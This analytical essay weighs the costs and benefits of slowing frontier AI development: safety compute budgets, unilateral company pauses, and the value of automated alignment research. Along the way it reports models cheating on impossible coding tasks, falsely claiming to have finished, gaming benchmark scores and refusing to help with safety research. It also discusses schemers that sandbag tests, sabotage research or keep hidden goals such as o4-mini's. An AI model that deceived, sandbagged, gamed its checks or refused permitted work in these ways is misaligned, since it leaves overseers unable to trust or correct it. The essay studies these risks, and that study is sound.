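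Taking the compute from capability research would remove about 25% more hazard per unit of compute moved, because slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each new model. But customers would wait longer for better models and for the end of the takeoff period, when the chips used for capability research become available. How much they lose by waiting depends on how many of those chips can serve them.

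If customers can use all the freed chips, their share of compute jumps to 95% after the takeoff period. They then lose a lot with every month of delay, and would lose less by giving up some compute now. If they can use none of the freed chips, their share stays at 45%, so they lose little from delay, and capability research should give up compute as well. The break-even share is 63.5%.

That threshold is based on the assumption that half of all compute goes to capability research at full speed. A company that devotes a larger share to capability research loses less time for each percentage point it gives up. Once that share passes 64%, research should be worthwhile even if customers could use every freed chip. The 64% is close to the other figure only by coincidence.

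Anthropic may be such a company. Gan calculates from its stock-market filing that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability work, especially as Anthropic already has more demand than it can serve. But the remaining 73% or more also includes free users, internal use and some safety research, so the share for capability research could still be below 64%. For OpenAI, Gan cites estimates of about three quarters in 2024, which is above 64%, and about half in 2025, which is below it.

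The threshold also depends on how quickly extra service loses value to customers. Gan assumes that four times as much service is worth twice as much to them. If it were worth only about 1.4 times as much, capability research should pay in every case. At the small budget, though, the argument about who pays has little effect on the result. Letting the company cut research as well lowers the risk by less than another percentage point in the standard scenario, even when customers cannot use the freed chips.

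On these figures, the AI Futures Project's 70% minimum would require Anthropic to offer outside users much more compute than it did in early 2026. That would slow its development without reducing its present sales, and could raise its revenue while demand exceeds supply. The 25% for safety would be a bigger change. By Anthropic's own rough labels for one week of 2026, safety took about 6% of its research compute, so the company would have to devote at least four times as much compute to safety. Current American policy has no such requirement. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to monitoring and independent audits, but Gan notes that it sets no amount of compute for safety research.

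### How far to trust the inputs

The 75% used in both models comes from the AI Futures Project's example and is a judgement. Gan compares it with a forecasting group's estimate of 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and with surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5% to 10%. Those figures should be lower because they do not assume a full-speed takeoff, but the gap is still wide. All of these estimates cover misalignment in general, not only scheming, so a model that openly disobeys, or does great harm by misunderstanding an instruction, also counts towards the 75%.

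The productivity of safety research is the weaker input because nobody has measured how much danger the research removes. Gan assumes that a month of research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. This figure comes from the same worked example. The AI Futures Project guessed that a risk cap could lower the risk from 75% to 40%, and Gan treats that drop as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. The models' results therefore depend on the group's guesses and cannot confirm them.

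There is reason to expect less than 8.3% for scheming in particular. In the models, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and comes, for example, from watching AI systems already in use. A developer would learn very little that way from a schemer that behaves well in use. Dedicated research has the same problem. Canale, for example, could reliably remove a planted backdoor only by knowing its trigger.

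Safety knowledge must also keep working on later models. If half of it stops working by the end of the takeoff period, the regulator can no longer keep both promises by learning first, even at the assumed productivity. That could easily happen with schemers, since a clever schemer may learn what to avoid from a test that exposes a clumsy one.

The models may understate the value of pacing, because the only risk they include is misalignment. Slower progress would also give governments time to prepare for misuse and job losses. Someone who thinks scheming is unlikely might support a rule for those reasons, but should count those benefits separately.

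### The bargain at a lower credence in scheming

Suppose a scheming model has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe at full speed and an honest model has none. The figures in the table are Gan's results for the assumed productivity, multiplied by the probability assigned to scheming.

| Credence in scheming | Risk at full speed | Removed by the small customer-funded budget | Removed by learning first for a year |
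|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18.8% | 6 points | 18.3 points |
| 10% | 7.5% | 2.4 points | 7.3 points |
| 1% | 0.75% | 0.24 points | 0.73 points |

Customers lose 0.37% of five years of services in the third column and 13% in the fourth. These losses are the same however likely scheming is thought to be, and they occur even if no model ever schemes.

Gan reduces the hazard in every month by the same proportion, and a 25% risk falls to 14%. But a 25% risk could also mean a one in three chance that the models are schemers, each as dangerous as before. The small budget then lowers the risk to a third of 51%, or 17%, which removes 8 points instead of 11. Halving the hazard nearly halves a small probability of disaster, but it takes a smaller fraction off a large one. People who agree on the overall risk can therefore disagree about what pacing is worth, if one is certain of a mild danger and the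 other sees only a chance of a great one.

Calculating the break-even credence requires a monetary value for the services. If five years of frontier AI services are worth $10 trillion, an invented figure, learning first costs $1.3 trillion. At Jones's value of a life, this large policy breaks even at a credence of about one in 45,000. If that valuation is a thousand times too high, the break-even credence is 2.2% for the large policy and 0.2% for the small budget. Someone whose credence is 1% would then support the small budget and reject the large policy. If the small budget is already in place, the break-even credence for what the large policy adds is 3.2%.

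Delay may matter more than the lost services. The small budget falls on customers and delays no new model, so it doesn't give a rival time to catch up. Learning first uses a year of the lead. At a credence of 1%, it reduces risk by less than 0.75 percentage points, so the policy does net harm if a rival that has caught up adds more risk than that. At 25%, the rival would have to add more than 18 points. Gan's models can't be used to estimate how much risk the rival would add, because they treat the rival as a fixed deadline. They also omit the benefits that the delayed models would have had outside the company's own services, such as earlier cures for disease.

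### Slowing down only past a threshold

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on innovation policy, examined the employees' letter in August 2026 and proposed something milder. The government and the companies would agree in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed that level, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff out of the dangerous research. The company could use them to serve more customers and build new applications with existing AI, or to work on safety research and society's defences. Under this plan, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

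For now, the proposal requires giving up very little. The institute does not argue that the automation of AI research already justifies such a shift. To prepare for one, it asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's office for testing AI, to write guidelines. It wants the office to have at least $84 million a year, about what OpenAI's estimated 20% monitoring overhead would add to the cost of $420 million worth of computing. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues summarise the proposal and say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, especially if a government regulates badly. They therefore look for measures that are cheap or useful even if the danger never appears, that do not slow the spread of existing AI, and that do not put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage.

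This would appeal to people who think scheming is unlikely, because most of the burden comes only if AI research reaches the threshold. The AI Futures Project would begin sooner, with a trial rule reserving a minimum share of compute, set between 5% and 20%, for safety research. It would slow development sharply once AI can do all of a company's software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. It worries that a government that waits may change its mind, or that people will still be arguing about whether AI has reached the milestone when it has already passed more dangerous ones.

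The choice of threshold matters especially for scheming. A rule that took effect at the first clear sign of a plot might never take effect, because a competent schemer would give no such sign. The Institute for Progress has in mind thresholds based on the research itself and how risky it is. Some of this can be observed even if a model is dishonest, such as how much of the work AI does without human review. Capability is harder to measure, since a schemer could deliberately do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project considers a related trick, in which a company trains its models to underperform, and expects auditors could usually expose it by training the models further on AI research tasks.

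An international agreement would need much better ways to check what data centres are doing. Fist and colleagues report that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world are working on this. If inspectors cannot tell a training run from the routine running of models for customers, they may have to shut down both, and the public would lose the existing services that the milder proposal is meant to protect.

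## One company stopping alone: the dispute over unilateral pauses

A company can also slow down without a law or a treaty. Its shareholders then bear the cost of losing customers and standing to rivals that carry on. The public loses mainly if a more dangerous rival moves ahead, and that loss is *e* in the decision rule. People who disagree about unilateral pauses mostly disagree about the value of *e*, which could be negative if one company's pause led others to stop too.

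Two companies have recently slowed down by choice. OpenAI paused in the summer, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), and Anthropic decided in November to delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Neither company stopped improving its models altogether.

### Amodei's case for slowing without stopping

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants every frontier developer to slow down without halting. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face, which he takes as a warning to the whole industry. Nobody was hurt, but he fears that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of models could take over computers across the internet and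 do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because the models of the time could not deceive or act coherently enough to be worth studying. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He believes that today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He also expects that if all the companies slow down together, none will lose commercial advantage and the United States will keep its lead. In September, therefore, the only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was admitting outside evaluators. Limits on the speed of progress would depend on other companies and governments.

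Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Amodei also thinks that a leading company can influence others to adopt safer practices. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, losing the lead can reduce safety even if the new leader is no less careful than the old one. But he concedes that a company has some of this influence without leading, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. His argument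 also suits Anthropic's investors, who want the company to stay ahead for other reasons.

Anthropic has nevertheless made some sacrifices on its own, including a six-week pause in pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights.

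Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that the delay is so large. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he estimates that it pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Even so, Anthropic loses very little of its lead. The delay also gives everyone else very little extra time, so nearly all its value must come from what Anthropic's staff do with the six weeks.

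The length of a pause is a poor guide to how much of a lead it uses up, because a shorter measure may delay progress more than a longer one. Anthropic is also trying a waiting period, during which its researchers are not allowed to use a new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

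Lifland has a larger disagreement with Amodei, who writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland takes this to mean that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough. He thinks that very low risk requires many years of slower development. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China's leaders were determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

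The two men differ over how much safer a year or two of work could make AI. If that is enough time to make it safe, American companies could almost finish the work before losing their lead. But most of the work would remain undone after even a perfectly executed domestic slowdown if it takes ten years.

### Saving the lead for later

In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) opposes stopping alone for a different reason. He criticises a position he names after its slogan, "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". As he describes it, SURA requires companies that take the danger seriously to stop even if their rivals do not. It also holds that their worried employees should resign, even from safety teams, and that a worried country should restrict AI even if other countries keep racing to develop it.

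Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A and hopes would last decades. His fallback if governments cannot agree on one is Plan C, in which the careful companies would build up as long a lead as possible over the careless ones. Just before their models became superintelligent, the careful companies would pause together and use the whole lead for safety research. They would release their system at the last moment before a careless company caught up. Alexander calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one for that situation.

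He wants to use the lead late because researchers would then have very advanced models to study and to help them. A company that stops now uses up its lead on weaker models and has nothing left when the danger is greatest. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley illustrates the same reasoning with numbers. The comment assumes that things go well 80% of the time if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI quickly, and 60% of the time if one of its rivals does. If Anthropic's withdrawal made a rival's victory certain, it would double the chance of disaster, from 20% to 40%.

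Nicholas Decker, who writes on economics, supports Alexander. Decker's *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) discloses that it was sponsored by Mechanize, Inc., which builds training environments for AI models and so has an interest in continued development. Decker promises that the sponsorship does not affect his views. He argues that safety measures such as monitoring and delay are costly, and that a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused now, he argues, the companies behind them would catch up, and all of them would take more risks to get ahead.

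Decker also thinks that a pause now would come too early, since he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within at least the next three years. He recalls that in 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2, a language model that now looks harmless, for fear of misuse. But a company with a four-month lead in 2026 would have to keep it for three years to use it for a pause in 2029, and Amodei says the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

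Decker's last point is that nobody will ever know for certain that an AI system is not secretly scheming, because people would need other AI systems to check it and those might be scheming too. A pause that lasts until somebody proves a model safe would therefore never end. This is a good objection to requiring proof before resuming, but it doesn't apply to a pause that ends on a fixed date or once rivals show by their behaviour that they will not join.

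### How long the lead is

Plan C is worth much more to a company with a long lead than to one with a short lead; Alexander's examples are six months and two months. Estimates of the American lead over China often range from four to eight months, and Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A single company's lead is shorter. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead it can use when the time comes.

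Gan's figure of about a year for a rival to catch up with a halted frontier is compatible with a lead of four to eight months. A rival that has today what the leader had six months ago may need more than six months to cover the same ground, because it may have fewer chips than the leader had and can no longer learn from the leader's new models once the leader stops.

By Gan's figures, a company that used its lead to put every chip on safety research would halve the hazard every 2.9 months. One month would lower it by about 21%, four months by 62% and a year by 94%. If safety research became three times as productive with stronger models, as Gan supposes in one variant, a single month of it at that later stage would lower the hazard by about half. This favours Alexander's timing, but it also shows how little Plan C offers a company whose lead is as short as CA23 estimates, since half of a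 large danger would still be a large danger.

The very advanced models that researchers would rely on are also the most likely to be capable schemers and might sabotage the work.

### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter a race

A small model shows how the danger of a catastrophe can fail to slow a race, even though everyone in it would suffer. Suppose that two companies are equally likely to win if both race. The winner gains *V* if there is no catastrophe. If anyone builds the system, a catastrophe happens with probability *q*, in which case each company loses *D*.

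If its rival is racing, a company that also races can expect

½(1 − *q*)*V* − *qD*.

If it pauses, the rival wins and the catastrophe is just as likely, so the company can expect

−*qD*.

The advantage of racing is the difference between them, ½(1 − *q*)*V*. The term *qD* cancels, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision. Racing is still the better choice when *q* is 90%, though its advantage is then small.

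The result depends on the assumption that the catastrophe is equally likely whether one company races or two. In practice a second racer probably adds some danger, because it builds another system that could go wrong and leaves the first less time for precautions. Let this extra probability be *δ*. The advantage of racing becomes

½(1 − *q* − *δ*)*V* − *δD*.

If the catastrophe is 20 times as bad as winning is good and *q* is 20%, an extra two percentage points of risk is enough to make pausing slightly better (0.39 − 0.40, with *V* set at 1). A company will therefore race if it thinks its own work hardly affects the total risk, but not if it thinks its work adds a few points. Alexander argues that a careful company lowers the risk by racing, which makes *δ* negative and gives the company a reason to race even if it doesn't care about *V*.

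If the rival has already stopped, however, a company that races gains 0.8 from the prize on average and loses 4 from the catastrophe, while one that pauses gains and loses nothing. Each company therefore prefers to pause if it is sure that the other will. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and it has two stable outcomes, one in which both race and one in which both stop. The companies in this example race because they doubt each other, so whether they stop depends largely on whether one company's pause could remove that doubt.

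### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a better one, in which a frontier company announces that it has stopped its large training runs, and perhaps also its small experiments aimed at greater capability. The company defines the pause to suit its own teams, which disrupts its work less than a definition negotiated with competitors would. It moves staff from capability research to alignment and products. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

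Pausing this way costs a company less than closing down. The company keeps its staff and continues to sell its existing models. If it has more customers than it can serve, as Anthropic does, it could also sell some of the computing capacity that the pause frees. It has to give up only part of its lead to find out whether others will follow. Lifland's proposal for the United States has the same form, with China as the rival.

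Suppose a company leads its nearest rival by four months, and both advance at the same speed. The company then pauses for six months. If the rival carries on, it catches up after four months and is two months ahead when the company resumes, so progress at the frontier stops for only four months. If the rival pauses for the same six months, the company keeps its four-month lead and progress at the frontier stops for all six.

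The risk figures below are invented. If the company's model is a schemer, it has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, which six months of safety research would lower to 15%. If the less careful rival's model is a schemer, the chance is 30%, which the same research would lower to 25%. The company has an 80% chance of reaching dangerous capabilities first, and each month it pauses alone lowers this chance by five percentage points.

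| What happens | Company's position when it resumes | Risk if the models are schemers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | 4 months ahead | 22% |
| The company pauses for six months, the rival carries on | 2 months behind | 22.5% |
| The company pauses for two months, then resumes because nobody has followed | 2 months ahead | 21.8% |
| Both pause for six months | 4 months ahead | 17% |

The lone six-month pause raises the risk slightly, as Alexander would expect, because the safety research does not quite offset the greater chance that the rival gets there first. But this harm is small compared with the benefit of a joint pause. If the chance that the rival will follow at once is more than about one in eleven, the company lowers the risk by committing to the full six months. A two-month trial lowers it a little even if the rival does not follow.

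A longer lead can reverse the result. Suppose the rival would need a year to catch up, and pausing alone for six months lowered the company's chance of being first only to 65%. The risk would then fall from 22% to about 20%.

The probability one assigns to scheming, on the other hand, does not affect which row is best, because it scales every row by the same factor. This holds as long as scheming is the only danger the rival poses. If the rival might also help an authoritarian government seize power, that danger does not shrink as scheming becomes less likely. Someone who thinks scheming unlikely then has more reason to oppose a lone pause than someone who thinks it likely.

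The rival also has reasons not to follow the leader in pausing. Suppose a third company is eight months behind the leader and refuses to stop. If the leader and the rival both pause for six months, the third company will be two months behind the leader and two months ahead of the rival, which will have dropped from second place to third. So the rival may want the third company to agree to pause first, and the third may want the same from a fourth.

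Irving also disputes Alexander's game theory. A company that promises to pause if others do must later act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing, and Irving observes that companies tend not to act on such evidence. He sees this as a problem even though a promise commits the company to less than an outright pause and so might seem easier to get. His own plan has some of the same difficulty, because someone in the paused company has to decide whether a rival that delays one training run has really followed. But that company has already stopped and stays paused while it decides, whereas a company that had only promised to pause would keep racing.

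The events of 2026 are weak evidence about whether one company's pause leads others to slow down. Anthropic delayed pre-training in November, three months after OpenAI's pause. Amodei had cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason for the whole industry to slow down, but he described the delay as Anthropic's decision to hold itself to a higher standard and did not present it as a response to OpenAI's pause.

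### Who counts as careful

Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts parts of Alexander's argument in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He agrees that a global pause would be best but may well not happen, which he calls Alexander's strongest point, and that extreme forms of SURA could damage the fallback plan. But he starts from the view that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. He expects that more moderate calls to stop would do some good even if the world ends up with Plan C, though he is unsure.

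He also argues that the world as a whole should work for a global pause and prepare in case it fails, but that one campaigner or one company need not do both. Some people can press companies to stop while others improve the safety research that the companies would rely on if they don't stop. Alexander worries that these efforts conflict, since a company that loses its most safety-minded employees is less likely to use its lead well. Neither of them has measured how often that happens.

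Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the idea that the good companies should win. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) argues that Plan C is in practice the same as an openly nationalist race, despite its more thoughtful tone, because in both, people who believe they are the good side accelerate to get there before the bad side. He appeals to a principle that Alexander defended in earlier essays, that people should prefer methods that would make the world better if everybody used them. Honest argument passes this test because it works better for people who are right, but building a lead in a dangerous technology works equally well for anyone, and everyone in the race can believe they deserve it. Buterin has only medium confidence in his conclusions.

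His objection matters for the calculation as well as for ethics. The company deciding whether to pause usually estimates *e* itself, and it has both commercial and personal reasons to think its rivals are more dangerous than it is. In the worked example, the lone six-month pause increases the risk only because the rival's model is assumed to be 1.5 times as dangerous as the company's. If both models had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the same pause would lower the risk from 20% to 17.5%, even if the rival carried on. When every company assumes it is safer than its rivals, they all conclude that pausing would be irresponsible.

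Alexander replied to Buterin with several analogies. He would like every country to give up its nuclear weapons under a treaty, but would not ask one country to disarm while its enemies stay armed. He also would not ask a good country stuck in a war to surrender. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes this reply and offers other comparisons. In one, drug cartels prepare to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a group of citizens raises its own army to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens' army or arrest it too.

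The two sets of analogies differ on whether the careful side's own weapon is dangerous to everyone. A country can normally rely on its nuclear weapons not to launch themselves. A careful company may be unable to rely on a scheming model in the same way, and if so, its lead offers much less protection than a stockpile does. Comparing a pause to disarmament is fairer when the concern is misuse, because that danger depends mainly on who controls the system.

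### Agreements between competitors

In the most valuable row of the table, two companies stop together, but the law may make this difficult. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict supply, and private parties who sue successfully can recover three times their losses. A court might treat an agreement to delay new models as such a restriction even if the companies made it for safety reasons. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support.

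One advantage of Irving's plan is that a company pausing alone makes no agreement with its competitors. That advantage shrinks if the company then negotiates a wider pause with them, as Irving hopes it will. Plan C needs legal protection even more, because it depends on the careful companies pausing together at the most dangerous moment. If they have a joint lead of two months and a regulator takes three months to approve the agreement, they will lose it before the pause begins. They would need permission well in advance, while the danger still looks distant to many of the officials who must grant it.

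If competitors were legally permitted to discuss when to release their models, they could also use the meetings to keep prices high, and customers would pay more whether or not any model was scheming. A government could limit the harm by allowing talks only about training and safety, with an official present, but each condition would take time to negotiate.

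## Postponing AI systems that could do safety research

Alexander would have the careful companies wait to use their lead until AI models are strong enough to help with safety research. Delay before then may slow that research, because it postpones the models' help and leaves researchers with weaker models to study. Some kinds of misbehaviour appear only in strong models.

Safety research lost to a postponement is one of the forgone benefits, but it is easier to weigh than most of them. Safety research and precautions both lower the risk of catastrophe, so one can compare their effects in percentage points without giving either a dollar value.

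### The objection in 2023

In 2023 campaigners wanted governments to stop companies from training models more powerful than GPT-4. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) objected that engineers rarely get a complex system right at the first attempt, so they have to see how it fails, correct it and test it again. She argued that a pause would disrupt this process, because researchers could test their ideas only on models like GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well.

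Belrose cited as evidence the period before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to experiment on. In her view, the theory and toy experiments they produced did very little good and may have done harm by spreading mistaken ideas. She expected a pause to bring back such a "winter". She also feared that chips would keep improving during a pause, so that AI would advance suddenly when it ended and researchers would have less time to study each new model. At the rate she cited, chips would offer 16 times as much performance for the money after ten years but only about a third more after one year, so this worry applies mainly to long pauses.

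No government imposed the ban, and stronger models did give researchers more to study. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites tests that used impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished.

Belrose also argued that ordinary training would almost surely weaken any secret plan, because the plan does nothing to earn a reward. This claim has held up less well, since o4-mini's secret goal of sabotaging GPT-5 still resurfaced in some situations after OpenAI had trained the model against scheming. Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) records that several of her critics foresaw this kind of trouble, replying that training a model to behave nicely might produce one that is nice only to people with power over it.

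### Claude as an alignment researcher

Belrose hoped that each generation of AI would help to align the next, and Anthropic has begun to test this. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem, which was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. People will face a similar problem when they have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. The strong model had 4 billion parameters and the weak one half a billion, and both had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The agents tried to raise the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

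(strong model's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score if trained on correct answers − weak model's score).

The score is 0 if the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have after learning from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work costing about $18,000.

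The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. The researchers suspect they applied the method badly, but they also warn that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the particular data and models they work with.

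A second experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered ten alignment failures with public benchmarks, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to read the literature, propose training methods and try each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor. Their best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, with no significant loss on three tests of general ability. The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

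For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, and the agents needed an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, while Anthropic paid the researchers $150 an hour. Excluding the processors for the training runs, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, less than one researcher working for eight hours.

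The comparison favoured the agents because they could learn from roughly 150 attempts at each failure, while the human researchers could not improve their ideas after submitting them. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human ideas closed 20%, but the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

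Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a production model, with more success than Wen and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a somewhat stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. But the score comes from the kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve on, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive much more reinforcement learning.

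### Research that nobody can score

Another version of Chen and colleagues' report has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Scheming is not well characterised, and no benchmark can directly measure it in a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Without a benchmark, automated researchers have no score to improve.

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates running experiments from working out what to measure. He expects AI to take over the experiments as a by-product of general progress, because the same skills advance capability research. Working out what to measure is harder to automate because there is no clear sign of success. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) supports this distinction, reporting that people still play a pivotal role when AI agents create benchmarks, particularly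 in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues found that starting from a human idea did not help their agents, but those agents already had their benchmarks.

Some results are also dangerous to check. A developer can test whether a new method improves a model's coding by having the model write code, but it cannot safely test whether a model would seize power by giving it the chance. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin (2026) suggests that this lack of safe feedback may make AI slower to automate alignment research than capability research.

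Bowkis and colleagues argue that even agents with no hidden aims could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, partly because agents built from the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies find no sign of scheming, and each has a 10% chance of missing a real schemer. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and they all fail when it is, the chance is at least 5%, and a hundred more studies resting on the same assumption would not bring it below that. Benchmark results therefore probably overstate how much protection is lost by delaying these agents.

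### If the researcher is a schemer

A scheming model has a reason to do safety research badly. It could design a test that its successor will pass, or choose training data that leaves the successor's hidden aims intact. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) rates research that subtly supports the wrong conclusion as more dangerous than refusing to help. A schemer would want work like Sonnet 5's on Opus 4.8 because it lets one model shape the aims of a stronger one.

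The research that a delay forgoes is therefore worth least when the model is a schemer, which is also when the delay is most useful. If honest research lowers the risk by *B* and a schemer's research lowers it by *S*, the expected loss from postponing the model is

(1 − *p*)*B* + *pS*.

Suppose postponing a model for a year lowers a schemer's chance of causing a catastrophe from 20% to 10%. In that year, an honest model would have done research that lowers the risk from later models by 2 percentage points. In the table, a schemer's research is either worthless (*S* = 0) or does as much harm as an honest model's research does good (*S* = −2).

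| Credence in scheming | Risk removed by postponing | Reduction forgone, if a schemer's research is worthless | Reduction forgone, if it is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 1.98 points | 1.96 points |
| 10% | 1 point | 1.8 points | 1.6 points |
| 25% | 2.5 points | 1.5 points | 1 point |

Someone who ignored sabotage would postpone the model if their credence that it was scheming exceeded 20%. Allowing for sabotage lowers that threshold to 17% if a scheming model's safety research would be worthless, and to 14% if it would be harmful. The objection that a scheming model might sabotage its research is sound, but at a credence of 10% it reduces the expected benefit of the research by only a tenth in the first case and a fifth in the second, and postponing the model still raises the total risk.

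However, the 2 points should not stay fixed. Anyone who gives this model a 1% chance of scheming probably thinks its successors are unlikely to scheme too, in which case there is less danger for safety research to remove. The research is most valuable if today's model is honest but a later one would not be.

Developers can also keep some of the value by choosing which tasks to give the models. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, suggests giving even untrusted models problems with a numerical result that anyone can verify. This works only if the model cannot fake the score. Wen and colleagues' agents worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score, and nobody on the team had predicted the agents' tricks. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope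 of a luckier score. They note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, whereas a schemer would.

Tests of current models have found little sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models as coding assistants inside an AI company and confirmed no case of a model sabotaging safety research. Two Claude models often refused to help with the research, so less of it would be lost by postponing their use. In *Gram* (2026), Google DeepMind reports that its Gemini models misbehaved in 2% to 3% of simulated runs that gave them a motive for sabotage, in many cases because they were overeager. The saboteurs these results rule out are mostly careless ones, since a schemer might have recognised the tests and behaved well.

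### What a month of delay is worth

The value of a delay also depends on its date. Gan calculates it for the same 18-month takeoff period as before, in which full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A month's pause is worth

*mA* − *w*,

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in the month, *A* is the hazard still to come, added up over the remaining months, and *w* is the hazard of keeping the present model for another month. At the start *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is only 0.002, because the first model is not very dangerous. The month therefore saves about 0.117 of cumulative hazard.

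Subtracting 0.117 from 1.386 leaves 1.269. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−1.269), or about 72%, so the month lowers the risk by 3 percentage points, from 75%. If only a schemer would cause the catastrophe and the credence in scheming is 10%, the same month lowers the risk from 7.5% to 7.2%.

If the company also moves the computing power freed by the pause into safety research, it learns 2.16 times as fast, and the first month saves 0.255, or about 7 points.

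A month's postponement is worth less the later it comes, because less danger lies ahead and the model that stays in use is more dangerous. At the usual level of safety research, the value turns negative at month 15.9. By Gan's formulas, about two thirds of the total hazard is still to come at that point, but another month with the existing model adds more danger than a month's research would remove. Moving the freed computing power into safety research delays that point only to month 16.7.

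### Waiting for better researchers

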